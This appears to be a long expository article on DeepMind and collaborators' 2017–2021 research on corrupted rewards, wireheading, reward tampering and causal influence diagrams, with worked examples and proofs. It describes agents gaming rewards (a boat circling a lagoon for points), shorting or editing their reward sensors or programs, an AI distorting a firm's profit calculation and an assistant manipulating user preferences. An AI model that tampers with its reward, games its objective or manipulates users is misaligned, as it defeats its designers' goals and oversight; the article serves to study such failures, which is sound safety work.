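# DeepMind's agent-incentives research, 2017–2021: from corrupted rewards to causal influence diagrams

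## Rewards, causes and the people behind the program

Agent-incentives research is a branch of AI safety that studies what an artificial agent stands to gain by learning or changing something, given the goal its designers have set. Between 2017 and 2021, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, Shane Legg and colleagues developed a mathematical account of these incentives at DeepMind (the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014), the Australian National University and the University of Oxford. They began with a fairly narrow worry. Many AI systems learn from a numerical reward supplied by a sensor, a program or a person pressing a button, and a capable enough agent could raise the reward by interfering with its source, leaving the task undone. The group modelled rewards that go wrong for any reason, designed agents with nothing to gain from interference, and ended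 with a general method for identifying an agent's incentives from a diagram of causes and effects.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ, over an episode of m steps.

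*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent can step in four directions, and it pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The state is the position of the agent and of every object. The reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in a marked goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose an episode has ten steps and a single diamond enters the goal area at step 6. If no other object enters and the diamond stays there, the agent receives 1 at each of the last five steps, for a total of 5. If it also pushes a rock in at step 8, the reward is 0 at each of the last three steps and the total drops to 2. An agent that doesn't know the rules at the start has to learn them from experience, so its choices depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards, not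 only on the present state.

The MDP assumes that time comes in steps, that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property), and that the transition probabilities never change. Everitt and colleagues regard these assumptions as fairly harmless, because one can divide time as finely as one likes and, if necessary, let the state be the physical state of the entire universe. They are more troubled by the assumption that the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward is the same as doing the job.

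### True and observed reward

The standard example of that assumption failing is a boat race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, trained an agent to play the video game CoastRunners and described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

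Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, took from such cases the distinction on which all the later work depends. The true reward (later papers also call it the intended reward) reflects what the designers want. The observed reward is the signal that the agent actually receives. In the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero, because the boat makes no progress and loses every race. (They quote the 20 percent as a margin over a winning strategy, which is not quite OpenAI's comparison.)

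In another of their examples, a hypothetical one, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that maximizes its observed reward will stay in the shower, whatever the true reward of standing there.

The two cases have different faults. The scoring software in CoastRunners worked as its programmers intended, and a better choice of reward would have fixed the problem. The robot may have an excellent reward function but get false readings because its sensor is wet. The 2017 model, an MDP with an added function that distorts the reward in some states, treats both cases alike, since in each the agent receives a higher reward than it should. Ordinary noise is a much milder problem. If a signal is too high on one visit and too low on the next, the errors average out and the agent still learns the right value.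 In the lagoon and the shower, the error is always in the same direction, and the agent's search for reward leads it to the states where the error occurs.

### Wireheading, instrumental goals and incentives

Wireheading goes a step further than the shower case, because the agent takes control of the mechanism that produces its reward and sets the reward to the maximum. The word alludes to experiments like those of James Olds and Peter Milner, who in 1954 put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that delivered the current, and forgot to eat and sleep.

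Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain the machine version with a chess player that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Put some numbers to it. If honest play wins six games in ten and loses the rest, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Altering the sensor so that it always reports a win is worth 1. A reinforcement learner picks the action a with the largest value of

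Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r,

where B(s | a) is its estimate of the chance that a leads to state s, B(r | s) its estimate of the chance of observing reward r there, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. If altering the sensor is among the available actions, that is the action it picks. Now replace the formula with Σ B(s | a) u(s), where u(s) scores the position on the board. The temptation disappears, because an altered sensor leaves the pieces where they were. The catch is that somebody has to write down u, which is easy for chess and very hard for a task such as making people happy. Rewards are attractive precisely because a supervisor can hand them out without being able to define what they are for.

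Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommend some careful engineering to keep the reward out of an agent's reach, but doubt that it is enough. Even the score in a board game exists physically in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with them. They treat wireheading as one form of reward hacking, their term for any clever solution that maximizes the formal objective but perverts its intent. The boat race is reward hacking without wireheading, since the boat never touched the score counter. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) keeps this distinction because the remedies differ. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls for an agent that has no control over its reward signal. In 2017 wireheading by a capable machine was largely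 a matter for thought experiments, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists reward tampering by language models among the behaviors that researchers have since produced under constructed conditions.

An agent can learn to tamper with its sensors without being programmed to, because tampering can be an instrumental goal, a means to another goal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, Everitt and colleagues define the term causally. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. On the grid, getting behind a diamond to push it toward the goal area meets this definition. So does editing the program that counts the diamonds, if the agent can reach that program and the edit raises the count.

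Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use "incentive" broadly to mean the secondary objectives that a goal and an environment together create. In their example, the video game Pong, an agent that maximizes its score has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and also to find out where those places are. Researchers can work out both incentives from the rules and the objective without looking inside the agent, which is a large part of the approach's appeal. But leaving the agent unexamined also limits what the analysis can predict, since an incentive describes what a sufficiently capable agent would gain, and a weak agent may never find the opportunity.

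### Causal graphs and interventions

The definition of an instrumental goal uses the word "cause" twice, and the group took the word's meaning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a causal graph, every variable is a node, every direct influence is an arrow, and the arrows never form a loop. Everitt and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a minor earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm determines whether the security company calls. The graph has arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. The arrows mean that outside interference with a node can affect the nodes downstream of it but not those upstream.

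Such interference is an intervention, which differs from an observation. Suppose that on a given night there is a 1 percent chance of a burglar and, independently, a 2 percent chance of an earthquake, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. It then rings on about 3 nights in 100, and someone who hears it should put the chance of a burglar at about 34 percent (0.01 divided by 0.0298). If a technician instead switches the alarm on by hand, the company is as likely to call as after any other alarm, but the chance of a burglar is still 1 percent.

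*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines interventions formally. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and a random input. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the paper's example, a recommendation system shows posts that influence a user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions influence the user's clicks. Fixing the posts by intervention and recomputing the other variables gives the effect of those posts on opinions and clicks, separate from whatever made the system choose them.

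The causal influence diagrams of 2019 are causal graphs with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the quantities it maximizes. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, though the functions behind the graph can still make the dependence zero. If there is no directed path from X to Y, X has no effect on Y. A graph can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish that one is present, as Everitt and colleagues point out in the tampering paper. For safety, ruling a goal out is the more useful of the two. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward program to the quantity the agent maximizes, the agent cannot increase that quantity by tampering with the program, however capable it becomes.

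### The researchers and their papers

Everitt worked on every paper listed below. He was at the Australian National University with Hutter when the work began, and had joined DeepMind by mid-2018. Krakovna, Kumar, Laurent Orseau, Pedro Ortega and DeepMind co-founder Legg also worked there. The Oxford connection came through Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute, who founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with Everitt in late 2020. Other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

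The work they could build on in 2016 was mostly theoretical. Hutter had developed a theory of universal agents, idealized learners that do without the Markov assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) used this theory in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. In the chess paper, Everitt and Hutter had already distinguished an inner reward from the one the agent observes. They also proposed value reinforcement learning, a variant of Daniel Dewey's value learning. In value learning, an agent tries to learn its true goal from what it observes, and in Everitt and Hutter's variant the reward is the evidence about that goal. Outside this line of work, Amodei and colleagues called for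 concrete safety problems on which researchers could run experiments with existing machine learning.

The main papers, dated by first release, are these:

- May 2017: *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg.
- May 2018: *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey by Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter.
- June 2018: *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report in which Everitt and Hutter sort the sources of misalignment by type.
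- November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Everitt, Legg and others, a research agenda for learning the reward function from interaction with the user.
- February 2019: *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Legg.
- June 2019: *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a workshop paper by Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg.
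- August 2019: *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, at first by Everitt and Hutter alone.
- January 2020: *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, by Carey, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg.
- November 2020: *REALab*, by Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, a framework for experiments on tampering, and with it *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues.
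- February 2021: *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg.
- 2021: *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Langlois and Everitt; *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, by Lewis Hammond, James Fox and colleagues; and *PyCID*, a software library by Fox, Everitt and colleagues.

After the work on corrupted rewards, the designs for tamper-resistant agents and the general theory of incentives developed in parallel, not one after the other. The first paper on causal influence diagrams came out in February 2019, six months before the paper on reward tampering, which uses the diagrams throughout. The Causal Incentives Working Group marks that first paper and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* as superseded by *Agent Incentives*. The tampering paper was instead revised, with Kumar and Krakovna added as authors, and appeared in the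 philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2021.

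## The 2017 model of a corrupted reward signal

An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which both defines the task and supplies the agent's feedback. Everitt and colleagues separated these two jobs by adding a single component. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is a tuple (S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C). S and A are finite sets of states and actions, R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and T is the transition function. Ṙ is the true reward function. C is the corruption function, which takes a state and the true reward there and returns the reward that reaches the agent. The observed reward in state s is therefore

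R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

In a state where the feedback works, C returns the true reward. In the household robot's shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and in the boat race it raises the reward in the lagoon. Wireheading corresponds to a set of corrupt states. The model also covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what a supervisor wants by watching the supervisor act. If the agent systematically misreads the supervisor's action in one state, it may conclude that the state is much better than it is, and Everitt and colleagues count this as reward corruption too.

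One could equally specify a CRMDP by its two reward functions, Ṙ and R̂, and leave C implicit. More recent definitions of reward hacking use two reward functions in this way. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

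### Worst-case regret and the no-free-lunch theorem

The agent doesn't know Ṙ or C in advance. Everitt and colleagues model its ignorance with a class of CRMDPs. The agent knows that its world belongs to the class, but not which member it is. Its policy can use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, but not the true rewards.

Let G(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect over t steps in world μ. The regret of π in μ is the shortfall against a policy that knows μ from the start:

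Reg(μ, π) = max G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π), with the maximum over all policies π′.

If the best policy would collect 90 and the agent collects 30, its regret is 60. The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret in any world of the class, so a policy that is perfect in 999 worlds but hopeless in one is scored only on that one.

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after a family of results showing that no optimization method beats the others on all problems.

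The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻, in which

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, r) = C(s, 1 − r).

Because the rewards are evenly spaced, 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is, so the class contains the mirror world as well. The observed rewards in the two worlds are identical, since C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). The policy has nothing else to go on and behaves the same way in both. But a step worth r in one world is worth 1 − r in the other, so

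G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.

Let best(μ) and worst(μ) be the highest and lowest expected totals of any policy in μ. A policy with expected total G(μ, π) in μ has expected total t − G(μ, π) in the mirror, so best(μ⁻) = t − worst(μ). The regret of π is therefore best(μ) − G(μ, π) in μ and G(μ, π) − worst(μ) in the mirror. These regrets add up to best(μ) − worst(μ), so at least one of them is at least half that gap. In the world where the gap is widest, it equals the largest regret any policy can have anywhere in the class, so π has at least half that regret in that world or in its mirror.

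Suppose the household robot can divide 100 steps between standing in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, and baking cakes, where it observes 0. In one possible world, both observed rewards are correct. In another, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering. A robot that always showers has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second, and a robot that always bakes has the reverse. Splitting the time evenly gives a regret of 50 in both worlds, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

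With more than two options, the worst case can be worse than the theorem's factor of two suggests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues cite the theorem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) and illustrate it with a corruption function that replaces all feedback with a constant. If the robot can switch freely between ten activities and always observes a reward of 0.5, there is at least one activity on which it spends, on average, no more than a tenth of its time. The robot cannot rule out that this activity has a true reward of 1 and the others 0. In that case its regret is at least 90% of the maximum, and choosing activities at random would do no worse. This fits Everitt and colleagues' interpretation that no agent can outperform a random one without assumptions about the corruption.

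Worst-case regret doesn't depend on how simple each hypothesis is, so it gives the robot no reason to believe its sensor just because a working sensor is a simpler hypothesis than one that reports everything backwards. It's also not clear that a preference for simplicity would be enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) studies the related problem of inferring people's preferences from their behavior when their rationality is unknown. It proves another no-free-lunch result and argues that a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the difficulty.

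Everitt and colleagues find their theorem unsurprising, because if any corruption function is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. They take the theorem as a reason to specify how the two rewards are related.

### Assumptions that make the problem easier

If every reading is right in the original world, then every reading is wrong in its mirror, except in states worth exactly ½, whose value is the same in both. A cap on the number of corrupt states therefore blocks the proof. The first assumption, limited reward corruption, sets such a cap by dividing the states into safe ones, none of which are corrupt, and risky ones, at most q of which are. For example, the safe states might be those where the robot is back in the laboratory and its makers have checked the equipment, and q might be a small fraction of the number of risky states. The assumption allows any amount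 of corruption if there are no safe states and q equals the total number of states, and it allows none if q = 0.

The second assumption is that the environment is easy in three ways. The agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so it can never get trapped. In every state, it has an action that keeps it there. High rewards are also common, meaning that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of them must have a true reward of ½ or more, and at least a third must have ⅔ or more. This condition excludes a hopeless case in which the only good state is a corrupt one with an observed reward of 0, so it looks the same as the states that really are worth 0.

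Everitt and colleagues admit that agents can rarely stay in one state outside toy problems. They defend the high-reward condition a little more, arguing that although rewards may be sparse, there are usually many ways to earn them. Such generous assumptions strengthen a negative result, because a hard environment can't explain the agent's failure, but they weaken a positive result that depends on them.

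They also considered and dropped a more natural-looking assumption, that the observed reward is always within some small ε of the true one. This would have made the problem almost trivial, because an agent that maximizes the average observed reward would overrate its own policy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, and so lose at most 2ε per step. But all of their examples violate the assumption by a wide margin. Even where it holds, it may not help much, because an error that is small next to the largest reward can still be larger than the average reward of any good policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal with a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function mistakenly gives some credit to a stepping stone on the way, the agent can average M/20 by staying there, which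 is more than it averages by going for the goal.

### Why reward as evidence is not enough

Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues compare two idealized agents. Both start with a belief distribution b that gives every world in the class some probability, and update it as they observe rewards. The RL agent picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The CR agent (for "corrupt reward") picks the policy with the highest expected true reward,

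Σ b(μ) G(μ, π), summed over all worlds μ in the class.

In simple settings, standard algorithms such as Q-learning converge to the RL agent. The CR agent treats the reward only as evidence, as in Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning. It has no incentive to inflate its observed reward, and it avoids states that it learns are probably corrupt and worth little, so one would expect it to do well.

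It can do as badly as the RL agent. For any number of risky states from two upward, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds that satisfies both assumptions, with at most two corrupt states, in which each agent has a worst-case average regret per step of

1 − 1/(number of risky states)

in the long run. With 100 risky states that is 0.99, when the most anyone could lose is 1. (In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues divide by the number of all states, which comes to the same thing only if none are safe.)

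Five risky states are enough to see how it happens. Let the agent move from any of them to any other in one step, or stay where it is, and let the possible rewards be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agent visits every state and observes the rewards in the second column. At least three worlds fit what it has observed:

| State | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B | True reward in world C |
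|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Nothing is corrupt in world A. States 1 and 5 are corrupt in world B, and states 1 and 4 are corrupt in world C. All three worlds meet the high-reward condition. The RL agent settles in state 5. In world B, it earns 0.2 per step there when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5.

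Suppose the CR agent initially trusts its sensor and gives the three worlds probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. The expected true reward of state 5 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.928, and state 4 comes second with 0.794. So the agent also settles in state 5, and has the same regret of 0.8 in world B. It never discovers its mistake there, because the observed reward in state 5 is 1 in all three worlds, so returning to that state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

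A more suspicious agent does no better. With probabilities of 40, 50 and 10 percent, the expected reward of state 5 falls to 0.6, and state 4 has the highest at 0.74. This agent is safe in world B, but in world C it stays forever in a state with a true reward of 0.2 while two others have a true reward of 1. The general proof works the same way. Whichever state s* the agent comes to prefer, there is a world with the same observations in which s* has the lowest possible true reward and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. If the agent prefers the state that looks worst, the proof can use a world without any corruption. The proof requires only that, in some world, the CR agent's prior makes one state strictly the best after the agent has visited them all. Almost every prior meets this condition, although a very uniform one may leave a tie.

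Everitt and colleagues also ran a Q-learning agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, a goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. After a million steps, the agent's average observed reward over 100 runs was 0.923 per step, and its average true reward was 0.0085. An agent moving at random would have received roughly 0.1. With four goal tiles instead of one, the true reward was almost the same, at 0.0092. The agent took a random action one time in ten and otherwise stayed on the corrupt tile. The experiment illustrates only the RL agent's failure, because it did not include a CR agent.

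### How much rests on the assumptions

The CR agent's failure depends heavily on measuring regret in the worst case. The first of the two CR agents above gave world B a probability of 9 percent, so by its own estimate its expected regret is 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072 per step. No other policy has a higher expected true reward under its probabilities, so it is behaving sensibly if those probabilities are reasonable. The argument for considering the worst case is that agents tend to prefer the corrupt states, as in the shower and lagoon examples. This is convincing for the RL agent, which goes wherever the observed reward is highest. It is weaker for the CR agent, because the corruption in world C has to inflate precisely the second-highest reward, and it is hard to think of a wet sensor or a scoring bug that would do so.

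The result also concerns agents that have explored everything and have unlimited time. A less capable agent may never encounter the corruption. For example, a robot that can't reach the shower won't short-circuit its sensor there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes capability an explicit variable. It proves that unless the proxy reward (an imperfect stand-in for the true reward) carries an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than an uninformed policy. With the same proxy, an agent whose capabilities are sufficiently constrained can do better than the uninformed policy. The CRMDP has no variable for capability, so it can't show when in an agent's development a corrupted reward would start to cause problems.

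Exploring everything also carries a danger that the easy-environment assumption hides. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes two worlds with accurate rewards. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. A robot that has to try the shower to learn what it is worth may have this problem on top of a corrupt reward. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), deals with traps and corrupt states together by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor, and proves that the average regret then goes to zero. The advisor has to stay out of corrupt states and avoid every catastrophe unaided, which Kosoy concedes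 is unrealistic for humans.

Other researchers have obtained better results by assuming more about the errors. In the five-state example every state is one step from every other, so no reward looks out of place. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighboring states while corrupt rewards jump, so an agent can identify the corrupt states from the rewards alone. This assumption suits a short circuit better than a supervisor whose standards slip a little every day. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do not restrict where the corruption falls and instead measure its total amount. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than the sum of that total and the square root of the number of episodes. This guarantee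 is useful against an adversary who interferes occasionally, but a shower that inflates the reward on every visit adds to the total without limit and makes the guarantee meaningless.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a milder fault, in which the reward is sometimes missing, as when a human supervisor leaves the room. The agent can tell when a reward is missing, so it can protect itself by assuming the worst about any action whose reward it can never observe. In a CRMDP, the agent can't tell a false reward from a true one. Pessimism doesn't help it choose among the five states above because, as far as it knows, each could have a true reward of 0.2.

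The assumption that q is small is probably the hardest to defend for realistic corruption. C is a fixed function of the state, so if the damage to the robot's sensor lasts, the state has to record whether the sensor is broken. A house with 20 positions becomes a world with 40 states, and the observed reward may be wrong in the 20 where the sensor is broken. The same thing happens with human feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and can influence what the user likes. Here the corruption is the gap between the preferences the user reports and the ones the user would hold without manipulation, and it depends on the user's state of mind. One successful manipulation could therefore corrupt all later feedback. Safe states can also be expensive. In another example from *REALab*, an AI system at a trading firm distorts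 the program that computes the firm's profit, and the firm could detect this by regularly selling everything it owns, at great cost.

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption function, when the signal about the current state is itself corrupt, and when there are infinitely many states. The first question later became one reason to abandon the fixed corruption function. Their immediate response was to keep the model and change two other conditions that the CR agent's failure depends on. The first is that the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state 2, where the sensor works, could receive a report on state 5 and discover that it was in world B. The second is that the agent always chooses the single state that looks best. Quantilization instead has it choose at random among several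 that look good.

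## Two remedies from 2017: cross-checked feedback and limited optimization

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If a fault inflates the reward in a self-observing state, it affects every observation the agent makes of that reward. Their first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states.

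### Decoupled feedback

In the extended model, each state s has its own observed reward function R̂ₛ, where R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward an agent in s observes for state s′. For example, the household robot might ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. At each step, the agent receives a randomly chosen s′ together with R̂ₛ(s′), which is either a reward or the symbol #. The symbol means the agent can't observe the reward of s′ from s. A reading is corrupt if R̂ₛ(s′) differs from the true reward Ṙ(s′).

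An observation graph shows which checks are possible. It has a node for each state, and an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can observe the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every arrow goes from a state back to itself. With decoupled feedback, several arrows can lead to the same node, so the agent can compare readings of the same reward from different states.

Comparing readings doesn't help if they can all be wrong together, because a consistent set of false readings looks exactly like a consistent set of true ones. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. Everitt and colleagues therefore adapt their cap on corruption. They assume that every reading taken in a safe state is true, whichever state it is about, and that at most q of the other states produce any false readings. Corruption now depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it is asking about,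 as it would with a wet sensor.

Their example has two states, two possible rewards (0 and 1) and q = 1. Each pair below gives the reward of state 1 and then that of state 2:

| Type of feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can be certain that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other rewards would mean that both states are corrupt, and at most one can be. The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0). It still has to allow for (0, 0), where state 2 is corrupt, and (1, 1), where state 1 is corrupt.

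The decoupled agent was a little lucky, because its readings agreed. Had it observed (1, 1) in state 2, it would have known that one of the states was corrupt, but not which. The general theorem requires enough readings to settle any disagreement. Suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. Then it can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state s′, it can observe the reward of s′ either

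- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

A reading from a safe state is true by assumption. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote among at least 2q + 1 readings. At most q of them are false, so at least q + 1 are true and agree with each other. In the five-state example q is 2, so the agent needs to observe every state from all five. In world B, where states 1 and 5 are corrupt, the readings from states 2, 3 and 4 all give the true reward of state 5, which is 0.2. Even if both corrupt states give it as 1, the majority vote is still 0.2, by three to two.

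The rest of the proof shows that the agent can collect these readings. An agent that moves at random eventually visits every state and, since the subject of each reading is random too, eventually gets every reading available. The expected time is at most

4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³,

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route. With ten states, four actions and D = 2, this comes to about two million steps. The bound is very crude, but all the proof needs is that it is finite.

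A second theorem shows that the CR agent's average regret goes to zero under the same conditions. This agent maximizes expected true reward, and it failed badly with ordinary feedback. The proof compares it with a policy that first learns the true rewards by moving at random and then applies a standard learning algorithm. That policy's average regret goes to zero in every world of the class. The CR agent, by definition, has the lowest expected regret of any policy under its own beliefs. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world it considers possible, its expected regret would eventually exceed the other policy's, which is a contradiction. The CR agent's earlier failure therefore came from having too little evidence about the true rewards, not from treating the observed reward as evidence.

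These conditions may not hold. A majority vote can work only if fewer than half of the states are corrupt. In the house where a broken sensor stays broken, 20 of the 40 states are corrupt, so the vote fails. The robot then depends on safe states, and the laboratory is safe only if the robot's makers repair the sensor or reach the robot through another channel. Mistaken supervisors are also a problem. If the person in the kitchen wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, they will probably still believe it in the laboratory, so the robot would get a false reading in every state where it can ask them. Everitt and colleagues accept that humans who are irrational or mistaken are likely to need different assumptions.

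### Inverse reinforcement learning, stories and human evaluations

They applied the theorem to three existing proposals for teaching an agent what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and an agent act in the same world and pursue the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward is, so the agent infers it from the human's actions. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested that agents learn values from stories, including news reports, fairy tales and novels. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Amodei and colleagues described, a human carefully evaluates a situation from time to time.

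Stories do well by the theorem's standard because the agent can hear them in many states and they can describe any state. Careful evaluations also do well, because the human can give them while the agent is back in the laboratory. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupt. CIRL is somewhere in between, because a person's choice between two actions gives information about the states they lead to. The agent therefore learns only about states a few steps away, and often from too few states for a vote.

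I would put less weight on the verdict about stories than on the others.

The theorem concerns the number of places where an agent can hear stories, but it cannot show that the stories reflect what the designers want. Everitt and colleagues mention that the selection of stories may be biased, and they describe a "wireheading" version of the agent that finds a state where all the stories are about its own greatness.

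Some safety researchers had thought CIRL was immune to wireheading, because the agent uses its observations only as evidence and gains nothing by corrupting them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample to the first view. The counterexample is easier to follow with the household robot.

Let the two states be the kitchen and the shower. The robot can go to either, or it can wait for guidance. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the person does, so the person's behavior there is uninformative. If it waits in the shower, the person signals "kitchen" or "shower", and the signal affects where the robot ends up. The robot always perceives the signal as "shower", and half the time it finds itself in the kitchen anyway. It considers two explanations:

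- The person prefers the kitchen and signals "kitchen". The signal works half the time, and the robot misperceives it.
- The person prefers the shower and signals "shower". The robot perceives this correctly, but the signal keeps it in the shower only half the time.

In Everitt and colleagues' version, an unknown number p determines how reliable the signals are. "Kitchen" moves the robot to the kitchen with probability 1 − p, and "shower" does so with probability 0.5 − p. The first explanation sets p to 0.5 and the second sets it to 0, so under both the robot moves to the kitchen half the time, and further observations can't distinguish them. If the robot thinks a working sensor is more likely than a faulty one, it concludes that the person prefers the shower and stays there permanently. If the first explanation is correct, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

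The blog post *CIRL Wireheading* presents the same example. One reader objected that it depends on a misperceived action. The reply was that neural networks do make such errors on adversarial examples (inputs that cause a network to misclassify them), and that a human who acts irrationally in one state, perhaps because of drugs or propaganda, would have much the same effect. The post also considers an agent that trusts an estimate only after several sources confirm it. This helps somewhat, but the problem can return if the shower is replaced with a cluster of corrupt states that all support one another. In the theorem's terms, the cluster raises q and therefore the number of observers the agent needs.

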